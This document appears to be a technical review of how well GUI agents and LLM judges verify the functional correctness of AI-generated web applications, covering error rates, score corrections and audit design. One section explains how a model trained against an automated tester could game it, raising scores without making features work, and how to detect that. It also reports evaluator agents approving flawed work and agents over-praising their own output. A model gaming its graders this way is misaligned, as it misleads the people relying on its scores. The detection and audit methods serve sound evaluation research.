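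The 41.80%, however, comes from the benchmark's own tests, which do check for required elements. So the training must have taught the model something useful beyond how to satisfy that loose rule.

A human audit of 100 verdicts on the trained model's pages found 15 mismatches. Five were conflicts between YES and NO, compared with one for Claude Sonnet 4 and three for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra false passes would be a warning sign, but the paper doesn't report how many of the five were false passes.

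These counts are too small to show whether the true rates differ. If the rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five. Reliably telling a 5% rate from a 1% rate would take nearly 300 verdicts per model. The audit also didn't compare the trained Qwen model with the same model before training, which would be more informative than comparing it with Claude.

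### Building a better reward

A GUI agent is a slow source of rewards. In an experiment with 102 websites, *InterWebCoder* (2026) found that the agent took 214 seconds per sample and accounted for 39.9% of the training time. At that speed, testing five attempts at each of WebGen-Agent's 500 requests would take about six days if the tests ran one at a time. Developers therefore have a reason to use cheaper models and shorter tests in training, where mistakes may do more harm. For example, *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its GPT-5.6 Terra assessor to eight turns per page.

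In *WebGrader*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested their grader before using it as a reward. From 100 working applications, they made 778 variants with one planted fault each. They improved the grader on some applications, measured it on others, and then froze it. The grader derives the required features from the request alone, so a missing feature counts as a failure, unlike in VisRL.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this grader scored 52.01% on *WebGen-Bench*, 7.88 points more than with a comparable reward based on appearance and scripts. *WebGen-Bench* uses a different kind of tester, so this gain is better evidence of real improvement than a higher score from the training grader would be. But the planted faults were meant to resemble natural programming mistakes, so catching them doesn't show that the grader would catch the faults that training against it might encourage.

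### Coding agents that test their own work

A coding agent can also open a browser during development and test its own application. In *Vibe Code Bench*, models that did this more often tended to score higher. Across 16 models, Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between browser calls per application and accuracy, which did not change when they controlled for how long each model took. GPT-5.2 averaged 26.4 browser calls and scored 53.5%, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 9.4 and scored 37.9%. The number of edits was almost unrelated to accuracy (r = 0.09).

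This doesn't show that self-testing caused the higher scores. A stronger model may both write better code and test more, and a model whose application never starts has little to test. Every model was instructed to test its deployment before submitting, so browser use may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Three of the weaker models also had no usable browser vision. With only 16 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.35 and 0.90.

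A direct test would give the same model the same requests with and without the browser. Tran and colleagues came close by turning off vision on 20 applications. Accuracy fell for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that testing helps with repairs. An agent had up to five attempts to fix each broken requirement in a set of games. It repaired 75.5% of them when its feedback included interaction with the game, compared with 55.4% when the feedback came from the code alone. The interactive judge was right about 81.6% of requirements, only slightly better than the 78% it would have scored by calling every requirement broken. An agent relying on such a judge will sometimes stop too early because the judge has wrongly passed a repair.

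Anthropic's engineering report of March 2026 on long-running coding agents describes what browser testing caught and missed. One agent built the application, and a separate evaluator clicked through it and reported problems. In a music production program, two features looked finished on the screen, but the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without capturing any sound.

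In early runs, the evaluator often tested superficially. Sometimes it found a real problem but decided it wasn't serious and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its instructions, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The report still recommends a separate evaluator, because agents tend to praise their own work and a separate evaluator is easier to make skeptical.

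Some misses come from the browser tools. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of other Anthropic work, notes that agents have trouble seeing the browser's built-in alert boxes. A coding agent could therefore try to fix a warning that already works.

### How to tell whether a model is gaming the tester

A model is gaming the tester if it learns to earn higher scores without making more features work. The clearest evidence would be the tester's scores rising during training while scores from blinded human raters, or from a different tester, do not.

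Suppose 40% of features work and the tester passes 96% of those, both before and after training. If the share of broken features that it passes rises from 19% to 50%, the measured pass rate will rise from 50% to 68% with no real improvement. In practice, a model could both improve and game the tester, in which case the human score would rise by less than the tester's.

To check for this, researchers could save the model at several points in training and have each version build applications from the same new requests. People would then use the applications without knowing which version built them or what the tester's verdicts were. Using a second automated tester instead of people would cost less, and it would be a warning if its scores stayed flat from version to version. Rising scores would be less reassuring than the same result from people, because the second tester may miss the same faults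 as the first.

No published study appears to have run this comparison with blinded human testers for web applications. Chi and colleagues came closest by training models on different reward models, including one based on recordings of an agent using each site. Each trained model scored higher on its own reward model. Among sites that built successfully, the model trained on the interaction-based reward gained 6.7 points in win rate over the base model, according to a separate judge calibrated to data from Arena, a site where people vote between models. That suggests a real improvement, but the judge was also a model, and it predicted which site people would prefer, not whether each feature worked.

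The training runs so far have also been small. VisRL ran for 100 steps, and WebGen-Agent's reinforcement learning made one pass through 500 requests. A longer run would give a model more chances to find and exploit the tester's mistakes, so even if one of these experiments showed no exploitation, it could still occur at a larger scale.

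## Would scripted tests or reading the source code be more reliable?

A script is more reliable than a GUI agent if the person writing it knows in advance where the controls are and what the application should store, but with generated applications that person usually knows neither. A model that reads the source code doesn't have to find anything on the screen, but in a direct comparison it made about as many mistakes as an agent, mostly by passing broken features. Having an agent operate the application and a program check the result looks more promising, though most of the evidence for this comes from desktop software.

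### Scripts at their best

A script clicks the same element and compares the same values every time. It runs in seconds, needs no model calls, and can check data that a GUI agent can't see. After a test booking, for example, a script can query the site's database and confirm that it contains one order for two nights at the right price.

Most of the effort in scripted testing goes into writing the scripts. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks checked by scripts, took about 1,800 person-hours for 369 tasks, according to *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that presents a system for generating practice websites for GUI agents. That is nearly five hours per task, including designing the task, setting it up and writing its script. A benchmark can spread this work over every model it tests, but only if the same scripts fit every application.

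*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes scripted tests fit the generated code by prescribing the names the code must use. The blog-list task mentioned earlier prescribes a class name, the file that should display the list, and the form in which the list receives its data. The benchmark has 50 projects of 20 tasks each, with an average of 3.6 browser scripts per task. Engineers with five to ten years of experience designed the projects, and the team checked them for ambiguous tasks and for tests that were too strict or not rigorous enough.

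This makes the script workable, but it turns a customer's request into a developer's specification. A customer who wants a blog would ask for a list of posts on the left. By naming the component and saying where it belongs, the benchmark does some of the coding model's design work. A list with the class name "post-item" would look and work the same to a visitor but fail the test. The score therefore partly measures how exactly a model follows technical instructions. That is useful to professional developers, who do write requests like this, but less useful to customers who can't write them.

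A faulty script is also expensive under Web-Bench's main score, which counts only the tasks completed before the first failure. If the test for task 6 rejects a correct solution, the model gets 5/20, or 25%, for that project, whatever it could have built afterwards. If 1% of tasks had such a test, scattered at random, a flawless coding model would average only about 90%. (A second score allows one retry with the error message, which might reveal what the script was looking for.)

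Another option is to write the script after the application exists, using the names on the actual page. *MacroBench* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested whether models can do this on seven sites that imitate services such as Airbnb and Reddit. The models read each page's HTML and wrote scripts to carry out tasks, and a program checked the outcome in the DOM and the database. The models succeeded on 91.7% of simple tasks but on none of the complex workflows. Current models would probably do much better, but the sites in that study worked, and a generated site may not. If a generated booking site seems to have no cancel button, someone still has to decide whether the button is missing or the model overlooked it, which is the same problem as with a GUI agent.

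### Correct work that scripts reject

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of its runs. The team checked every run the scripts had accepted and found no mistakes. Two annotators then went through the rejected runs. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 in common.

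Counting those 34, the agent completed about 65% of the tasks. The scripts had rejected about one in seven of its successful runs, and about one in five of their rejections was wrong. The examples show how this happens:

- The agent had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It typed commands instead of using the browser's menus, and the script failed it.
- The agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
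- The agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only at column C.

Many people would agree with the script's verdict in the last case, since a new column normally goes next to the existing ones. The other two are clearly false failures.

These were desktop tasks, so the rates may not apply to generated web applications. Scripts could easily do worse there, because every OSWorld run uses the same copy of Chrome, while every generated application has its own design, though prescribing names would reduce the problem. Scripts may also wrongly accept some generated applications, even though they wrongly accepted no desktop runs. A script that checks for one new order in the database will pass a site that charges the wrong price, unless its author also thought to check the price.

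Running the script again doesn't help with errors like these, because it will reject "Mount Huashan.jpg" every time.

### Reading the code instead

For the 502 test cases in WebDevJudge-Unit, Li and colleagues also gave two models the source code without a browser. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 90.0%, and DeepSeek-V3 had 69.6% and 93.5%. As before, "positive" means that the feature works. The percentages imply these counts:

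| Judge | Working features failed (of 279) | Broken features passed (of 223) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 28 | 97 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 18 | 114 | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the browser | 83 | 42 | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the GUI agent made the same number of mistakes, but GPT-4.1 would have overestimated the true pass rate of 56%, reporting 69%, and the agent would have underestimated it, reporting 47%.

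A code reader passes broken features because it can find code that looks right without testing whether it works. Suppose a booking site has a well-written function for canceling orders, but the coding model never connected it to the cancel button. The reader finds the function and may conclude that users can cancel.

Code can be correct but useless because a fault elsewhere stops users from reaching it. In the code-coverage experiment by Liu and colleagues, fewer than 70% of the functions ran in 15 of the 360 applications, even with guidance. They typically found a blocking fault in these applications, such as an error on the entry page or a broken step that everything else depended on.

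A code reader is less likely than the agent to overlook a menu, since it sees the whole application at once. It could also catch some faults that don't show on the screen, such as a total written into the code as a fixed number or a Save button that only displays a message. WebDevJudge-Unit doesn't show how often that happens.

The equal accuracy of GPT-4.1 and the agent depends on the mix of working and broken features. If 90% of the features worked and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would be right 87% of the time and the agent 71%, both below the 90% that a judge would get by passing every feature. If only 20% worked, GPT-4.1 would be right 63% of the time and the agent 79%.

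GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are old models, and a current one would probably trace the code more carefully. But in the 2026 game-repair experiment by Chi and colleagues, feedback based on code alone still led to fewer repairs than feedback that included interaction.

### Predicting which site people prefer

The main benchmark in *WebDevJudge* is harder. Experts compared 654 pairs of websites, each pair built from the same request, and the judge has to predict whether the experts preferred the first site, preferred the second or called it a tie. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched the experts on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for human judges. The best agent workflow reached only 60.6%.

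The gap between the agent and GPT-4.1 is partly due to the set-up, because GPT-4.1 saw both sites side by side while the agent workflow scored each site separately. When ordinary models scored the sites separately too, the best of them reached 63.9%, which put the agent about 3 points behind instead of 10. Li and colleagues attribute the agent's low score to errors that build up as it plans the tests, carries them out and summarizes the results.

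None of this shows which judge is better at telling whether features work, because people also care about appearance. In one pair that Liu and colleagues describe, one application had a polished interface but crashed during its main function, while the other looked plainer but worked. The human rater preferred the one that crashed. WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ranked the working one higher, which counted against it as a disagreement. A perfect judge of functional correctness would lose points in the same way.

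WebCraftBench, which also uses an agent, matched human preferences on 85.3% of 197 pairs. The two studies used different pairs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but agent-based methods can evidently do better than 60.6%.

### Accepting a feature if either judge does

Because the agent and the code reader make opposite errors, Li and colleagues tried combining them. A model judged the static parts of each site, and an interactive feature passed if either the model or the agent accepted it. Agreement with the experts' preferences rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1, and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3. Each gain amounts to about eight of the 654 pairs.

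The small gain may be partly due to the rule for combining the judges. Accepting a feature if either judge does removes many false fails but keeps the false passes of both. If the errors of GPT-4.1 and the agent on WebDevJudge-Unit were independent, the combination would fail only about 8 working features but pass about 121 broken ones. Its accuracy would be 74%, slightly worse than either judge alone.

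It would be more useful to have a person check the cases where the two judges disagree. On the same assumption, the judges would agree on about 61% of the cases and be right in 91% of those, leaving 39% to check. In practice some errors would overlap, as when both kinds of judge rejected the "Presentation" row in the grading form, so the 91% is probably too high.

### Letting a program check the result

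A hybrid test can have the agent find the controls and a program check the exact value or stored record. *WebTestPilot*'s assertions do this for values visible on the page.

The system that Zhang and colleagues built also checks stored data. It generates a website, a set of tasks and a program that checks whether an agent has completed each one. For a restaurant site, one task is to subscribe to a newsletter with weekly specials. The checker looks in the browser's storage for three things:

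| What the checker looks for | Credit |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted a valid email address and chose weekly specials | 0.35 |
| The stored subscription has the same email address | 0.30 |
| The site's confirmation refers to that subscription | 0.35 |

An agent that wrote a subscription directly into storage, without using the form, would fail the first check. People reviewed 100 of the generated tasks, and 95 passed. To pass, a task had to be clear and feasible, and its checker had to judge completion correctly, so some of the five failures may have had causes other than a faulty checker. With a sample of 100, the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%.

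A benchmark of coding models can't copy this method directly. The system can find the subscription record because it designed the site's storage, and its checkers grade an agent on a site that is supposed to work. When another model builds the site, the record could have any name and format. If that model also wrote the checker, it would be grading its own work.

A benchmark can instead specify the storage and leave the interface open. Lu and colleagues' full-stack benchmark comes close by requiring the database log to support the agent's verdict. Liu and colleagues also list two 2026 benchmarks, WebRISE and I-WebGenBench, that combine rules with a model's judgment. I-WebGenBench applies standard actions to each component it finds and records the changes in the DOM.

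Cui and colleagues' own system, VAGEN, shows that a judge can be more accurate when it can check for itself. VAGEN judges whether another agent has completed a computer task, starting with the final screenshot and a summary of that agent's actions. If these aren't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots, and then it can run commands, write short programs or operate the computer itself. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, it matched the human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that used the same model but saw only the recording. Measured against the faulty OSWorld scripts instead of the human labels, VAGEN's accuracy would have been only 83.1%.

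Most of the gain came from letting the judge operate the computer. Removing that ability lowered its accuracy, measured against the scripts, from 83.1% to 79.4%. Removing its access to commands and programs instead lowered accuracy only to 82.0%, although the judge then needed more steps.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 516 recorded runs of search, office, file and database tasks. When judges could use tools to gather evidence instead of only reading the record, average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain was largest for PowerPoint tasks, at 31 and 25 points. It was only 2 and 6 points for database tasks, where a judge can look up the exact stored records. Access to the stored data evidently isn't enough if a model still has to decide what to look up and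 what the answer means.

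## What validation is needed before a pass rate counts as functional correctness?

The validation a pass rate needs depends on what someone wants to claim with it. People use the same benchmark run to support four different claims:

| Claim | What could make it wrong | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This feature works | A false pass on this one test | A person trying the feature |
| 62% of this model's features work | False passes and false fails that don't cancel out | An audit large enough to estimate both error rates |
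| Model A beats model B | Error rates that differ between the two models' applications | An audit of each model |
| This application is fit for use | Any serious fault, tested or not | Tests of everything its users need |

Checking whether one feature works takes a minute, but judging whether the whole application is fit for use is much harder, even with a good tester. Suppose the tester passes 96% of working features and 19% of broken ones, as in the *EvoWeb* audit, and its errors are independent. An application with 20 working features then has only a 44% chance of passing all 20 tests, while one with 19 working features and one broken one has a 9% chance. Passing every test is therefore fairly good evidence that those 20 features work, but it doesn't show whether anything outside the tests works.

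Benchmarks mostly publish scores and rankings, and some simple algebra shows what the tester's errors do to both.

### From the measured rate to the true one

Let p be the share of features that really work, s the share of working features that the tester passes (its sensitivity), and c the share of broken features that it fails (its specificity). The earlier formula for the measured pass rate, q, then becomes

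q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' work.

UI-TARS-1.5 had s = 0.703 and c = 0.812 on WebDevJudge-Unit, the set of 502 test cases that people had checked on live pages. With those rates, two good coding models would score as follows:

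| | Features that work | s | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 80% | 0.703 | 60% |
| Model A | 90% | 0.703 | 65% |
| Model A, with layouts the agent finds harder | 90% | 0.60 | 56% |

The 10-point gap shrinks to 5 points when the error rates are equal, and with the lower s, the better model scores 4 points below the worse one.

A reader can estimate how fragile a lead is without an audit. If 80% of the features work for both models, a difference in s, the rate at which the tester passes working features, moves their measured pass rates apart by 0.8 times that difference. A 5-point lead could therefore come entirely from a difference of about 6 points in s.

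The correction also shows how little a bare "62%" means. These are the true rates it would imply with the error rates of four testers:

| Tester | s | c | True rate if the measured rate is 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 84% |
| *EvoWeb*'s tester, counting PARTIAL as a fail | 0.96 | 0.81 | 56% |
| AppEvalPilot with Gemini 3 Flash and two rounds of DiagEval | 0.84 | 0.72 | 61% |
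| AppEvalPilot with Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.59 | 0.83 | 107% |

The last answer is impossible because it exceeds 100%. A tester that passes 59% of working features and a smaller share of broken ones can't reach a 62% pass rate even on perfect applications, apart from sampling error. If it does, its error rates on these applications must differ from those in the audit. An answer of 84% could be just as wrong, but the error would be harder to notice because 84% is a plausible value.

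The formula also breaks down when s + c − 1 is close to zero. When Hong and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash as a tester without AppEvalPilot, it marked 40 of the 279 working features (14%) and 33 of the 223 broken ones (15%) as failing. Its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether a feature worked, so no correction could recover the true pass rate from them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random judging as an assumption of the estimator.

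### Why borrowed error rates are risky

It's tempting to measure s and c once and use them for every model and benchmark. The counts that Hong and colleagues publish for two sets of generated applications make it possible to see how well that works. The table takes AppEvalPilot's error rates from WebDevJudge-Unit and uses them to correct its pass rate on RealDevBench, where 79% of the cases really worked:

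| Evaluator model | Measured on RealDevBench | Corrected with the borrowed rates | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 84% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 98% | 79% |

The correction removes most of the error with Gemini 3 Flash, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it turns a score that was 18 points too low into one that is 19 points too high. This is because Opus caught 89% of the broken features in WebDevJudge-Unit but only 73% in RealDevBench, where it also passed more of the working ones.

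Error rates can differ just as much between systems on the same tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, compared a GPT-4o judge with human labels for six agents that carry out tasks on real websites. The systems under test were the agents, not generated applications, and people labeled the recorded runs. The published success and agreement rates imply these values of s and c for the two best agents:

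| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, GPT-4o judge | Agreement | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 81.8% | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The judge more than doubles Operator's lead, from 5 points to 12, but a table of agreement rates alone would not reveal this because the rates are within 3 points of each other. Correcting Claude's score with Operator's error rates would give 40%, much further from the human figure than the uncorrected 59.7%.

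*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against this practice, which it calls shared calibration. It accepts error rates shared across models only with a justification, and recommends reporting the judge's s, c and J = s + c − 1. A large difference in J between the compared models is a strong warning sign, but a small difference is not reassuring. In the example above, J is 0.57 for both agents because Operator's higher s almost exactly offsets its lower c, so checking J alone would miss the problem.

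For generated applications, s could vary because models lay out their pages differently, and c could vary because their bugs differ. Nukrai and colleagues found that incorrect values accounted for 21.3% of the failed tests of Fable 5, the strongest model in *EvoWeb*, and 14.6% of those of the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Missing data or controls accounted for 23.6% and 31.2%. A wrong total is probably easier to overlook than a missing page, so the tester may miss a larger share of the stronger model's faults. (These shares cover only the faults the tester caught, so they can't show how many it missed.)

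### How to run the audit

Human auditors should use the live application, not the tester's recording. They should start from the same data as the tester but be free to take different steps. They shouldn't know the tester's verdict or which model built the application.

They also need a written rule for borderline cases before they start. Li and colleagues had two experts compare pairs of websites and choose the better one or call a tie. The experts agreed on 65% of the pairs without written criteria, and on 92% of a set of pairs with them. When ties were left out, they agreed on 91.3% even without the criteria, so most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. PARTIAL probably causes similar disagreement in functional tests, and a rule such as "PARTIAL only if the user could still finish the task" might remove much of it.

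At least two people should judge each case independently, with a third to settle disputes, as in the study by Xue and colleagues. The rate at which the first two agreed should be published, because it shows how much of the tester's apparent error could come from people disagreeing about the correct verdict.

Because a plain random sample often contains few fails, auditors can instead sample equally from the passes and the fails, as long as they weight the results afterwards. Suppose a tester gives one model 900 YES verdicts and 100 NO verdicts, and people re-test 100 of each:

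| Tester's verdict | All cases | Re-tested | Feature works | Feature is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 900 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| NO | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The raw agreement is 165 out of 200, or 82.5%. But each re-tested YES represents nine cases and each re-tested NO only one, so the correct figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. With the same weights, an estimated 885 features work (855 marked YES and 30 marked NO), which gives a true pass rate of 88.5%. The correction formula isn't needed because the audit covers the model being scored.

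The sample is also large enough to estimate s well, at 855/885, or 97%. The estimate of c, at 70/(70 + 45), or 61%, is much less certain because the 45 false passes are extrapolated from five cases. With a sample of 100, the real number of false passes could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 100, which would put c between roughly 41% and 80%.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind in *CUA-Universe* for a model that judges whether an agent has completed a task in desktop software. For each of 16 applications, they sampled 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected. Three annotators, who couldn't see the judge's scores, labeled each run as a full success, partial success or failure. The team then weighted each application's results by the judge's actual acceptance rate, which ranged from 46% to 59%. Weighted agreement was 97.0%, with a Cohen's kappa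 of 0.94.

Those rates were so close to half that weighting barely changed the agreement, which is 96.9% unweighted. Weighting matters more for the false-fail rate. Shi and colleagues report a "false-negative rate" of 5.2%, but this is the share of *rejected* runs that had really succeeded. With the actual acceptance rates, the judge rejected about 4% of the *successful* runs. If it had accepted only 20% of the runs, the same 5.2% would mean it had rejected 17% of the successes.

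The high agreement also depends on counting partial successes as failures. Of the 480 rejected runs, 406 were partial successes. If partial success had counted as success, agreement on the sampled runs would have been 55%. The runs were also of computer-use agents in working software, so the 97% agreement doesn't apply to a tester of generated applications, which has to operate the software as well as judge the result.

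Weighting is useful for other kinds of balanced sample too. The *EvoWeb* audit gave equal weight to tests of new, combined and earlier features, but the follow-up requests contain them in a ratio of 3:1:1. With the real mix, the tester's average excess over the engineers falls from 2.3 points to

0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.2 points

The audit is not very expensive. *WebGen-Bench* estimates that judging one case takes a person one minute and costs $0.58. If two people judged 300 cases and a third judged the 10% on which they disagreed, the work would take 10.5 hours in total and cost about $370. Auditing ten coding models separately would cost about $3,700, and longer tests would cost more.

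### How wide the interval should be

A corrected score carries two kinds of sampling error, one from the benchmark's own test cases and one from the audit that estimated s and c. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that published scores usually ignore both, and gives a method for intervals that include them. If n is the number of test cases in the benchmark and the audit contains m₁ working and m₀ broken features, a standard approximation for the standard error of p is

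√[ q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)

A measured pass rate of 62% on 647 cases has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Correcting it with the UI-TARS error rates, which come from an audit of 279 working and 223 broken features, gives 84% with an interval of ±11 points, or 72 to 95%. If the audit had covered only 50 working and 50 broken features, the interval would be ±22 points. A correction based on a small audit can therefore be imprecise, but it is still better than trusting a precise rate that is wrong.

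Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every test as independent. If a generated site has a broken menu, several of its tests may fail together. With m tests per application and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 applications with six tests each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5. The 600 tests therefore give as much information as 240 independent ones, and the interval around a measured 62% widens from ±4 points to ±6. In practice it's simpler to resample whole applications many times and see how much the score varies, as *GUITAR-Bench* does. The *EvoWeb* audit calculates its intervals as if all 300 runs were independent, but the sample was spread over many builds, so accounting for correlation would probably widen them only modestly.

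A different correction avoids dividing by s + c − 1 and also handles PARTIAL without extra work. It comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in *Science* in 2023. In its simplest form,

corrected score = tester's average on all cases + average of (human score − tester's score) on the audited cases

The audited cases must be a random sample of the cases in the score, or be weighted to match one. The *EvoWeb* audit of 300 runs shows how much precision this can add. The human scores vary widely, so their average alone would have an interval of about ±4.6 points. The differences between the human scores and the tester's vary much less, so adding the average difference to the tester's score on a much larger pool would narrow the interval to about ±2.7 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 860 of them, nearly three times as many.

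*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a related estimator that first replaces each verdict with its expected human score. In the *EvoWeb* audit, the expected scores would be 0.95 for a YES, 0.43 for a PARTIAL and 0.11 for a NO, close to the 1, 0.5 and 0 that the benchmark awards. The expected scores would differ for a model with fewer working features, because more of its YES verdicts would be wrong.

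Suppose auditors want to compare two models, and the differences between human and tester verdicts vary as much for each model as they did in the *EvoWeb* audit. They would need about 180 cases per model to estimate the gap between the two corrected pass rates to within 5 points. Estimating it to within 1 point would take about 4,400 cases per model, but *EvoWeb* has only about 1,600. Auditors would therefore have to re-test everything by hand, and the result would still cover only one set of builds.

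The tester's bias matters most when models score nearly the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that in a near-tie, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, people gave the agents SeeAct and Browser Use success rates of 30.7% and 30.0%, while the GPT-4o judge gave them 39.8% and 40.1%, reversing their order. Both gaps are too small to mean much, so the two agents are best treated as tied.

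### Applications with a known answer

If 90% of the features work, auditors must judge about 2,000 ordinary cases to find 200 broken ones. Researchers can get broken cases directly from controls, which are applications they already know to be working or broken.

To measure false fails, engineers could take a few applications from each coding model and repair them until every feature works, changing the layout as little as possible. Any fail the tester then reports is false, and because the layouts are still the model's own, the result estimates s for that model. This requires a reasonably large number of tests, because a tester that makes no mistakes on 60 independent tests could still have a false-fail rate as high as 5%.

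Defects can then be planted in the repaired applications, one at a time, to measure c. Twenty applications with ten defects each give 200 broken features. The defects should resemble those that models actually produce, which is hard to achieve. WebDevJudge-Unit didn't use planted defects, but its breakdown shows why the choice of defects matters. Li and colleagues classified 35.9% of its impossible tasks as involving an element that didn't work and 30.9% as involving a missing element. None of their eight categories covers wrong calculations or data that disappears after a reload. The 0.812 for UI-TARS therefore mostly measures how well it detects broken or missing elements, and it could be much lower on subtle faults.

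A page whose interactive elements do nothing is an even easier control to build. It should fail every functional test, and any YES would need an explanation.

Repeated runs are a useful control too, but they can't reveal an error that the tester makes every time. Xue and colleagues ran their judge three times, and the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points. With GPT-4o, the judge overestimated every success rate, by 7.8 points on average. A narrow range over repeated runs would have made those scores look more trustworthy than they were.

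A second evaluator model has a similar limit, since two models can make the same mistakes. It is probably most useful for choosing which cases people should re-test. Auditors could re-test every case on which the two models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, then weight the results as before. If they skipped the cases of agreement, they would miss every mistake that both models make.

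### What the benchmarks report

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A benchmark has task validity if a system can succeed at the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if it reports success when, and only when, the task has succeeded. The checks above all concern outcome validity. A tester with perfect verdicts would still lack task validity as a measure of functional correctness if its tests never reload a page or try a forbidden input.

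An answer to the checklist can be short. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark of AI agents doing machine-learning research for the sciences, covers the isolated test data, the separate agent that computes the scores, the auditing agent checked against human judgment, and the variation between runs in two paragraphs. It then reports its main gap, which is that no human researchers attempted the tasks.

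The main benchmarks that use GUI agents to test generated web applications report some of this evidence. A dash means that no such result appears to have been published:

| Benchmark | Human check of verdicts | Agreement for each coding model | False passes and false fails | Same build tested again | Several builds | Other evaluator models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGen-Bench* | Three people on the live site, a fourth for disputes | Yes, for three | — | — | — | — |
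| *Vibe Code Bench* | Two people per test on the live site | — | — | Five runs | Five builds | Three |
| *Vision2Web* | 250 test nodes | — | — | — | — | One |
| *WebUIProof* | 100 cases per model | Yes, for three | — | — | — | — |
| *EvoWeb* | 300 runs, mostly from recordings | — | Yes, pooled over models | — | Three builds, seven models | Three |

*Vibe Code Bench* has the strongest evidence on repeated runs, and *EvoWeb* has the strongest on the direction of the errors. Neither gives error rates for each coding model, so their rankings depend on the assumption that s and c are about equal across coding models. *EvoWeb*'s ranking held up fairly well under three other evaluators, which makes a large difference in s or c less likely, unless all four evaluators struggle with the same layouts. None of the five papers appears to report results on known-good applications or planted defects, or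 a pass rate corrected for the tester's errors.

*WebGen-Bench* could fill part of this gap without any more testing. Its human testers covered all the test cases for three coding models, but the paper gives only the agreement rate and the total number of each verdict. A table comparing the agent's and human verdicts on each test case would give s and c for each of those models.
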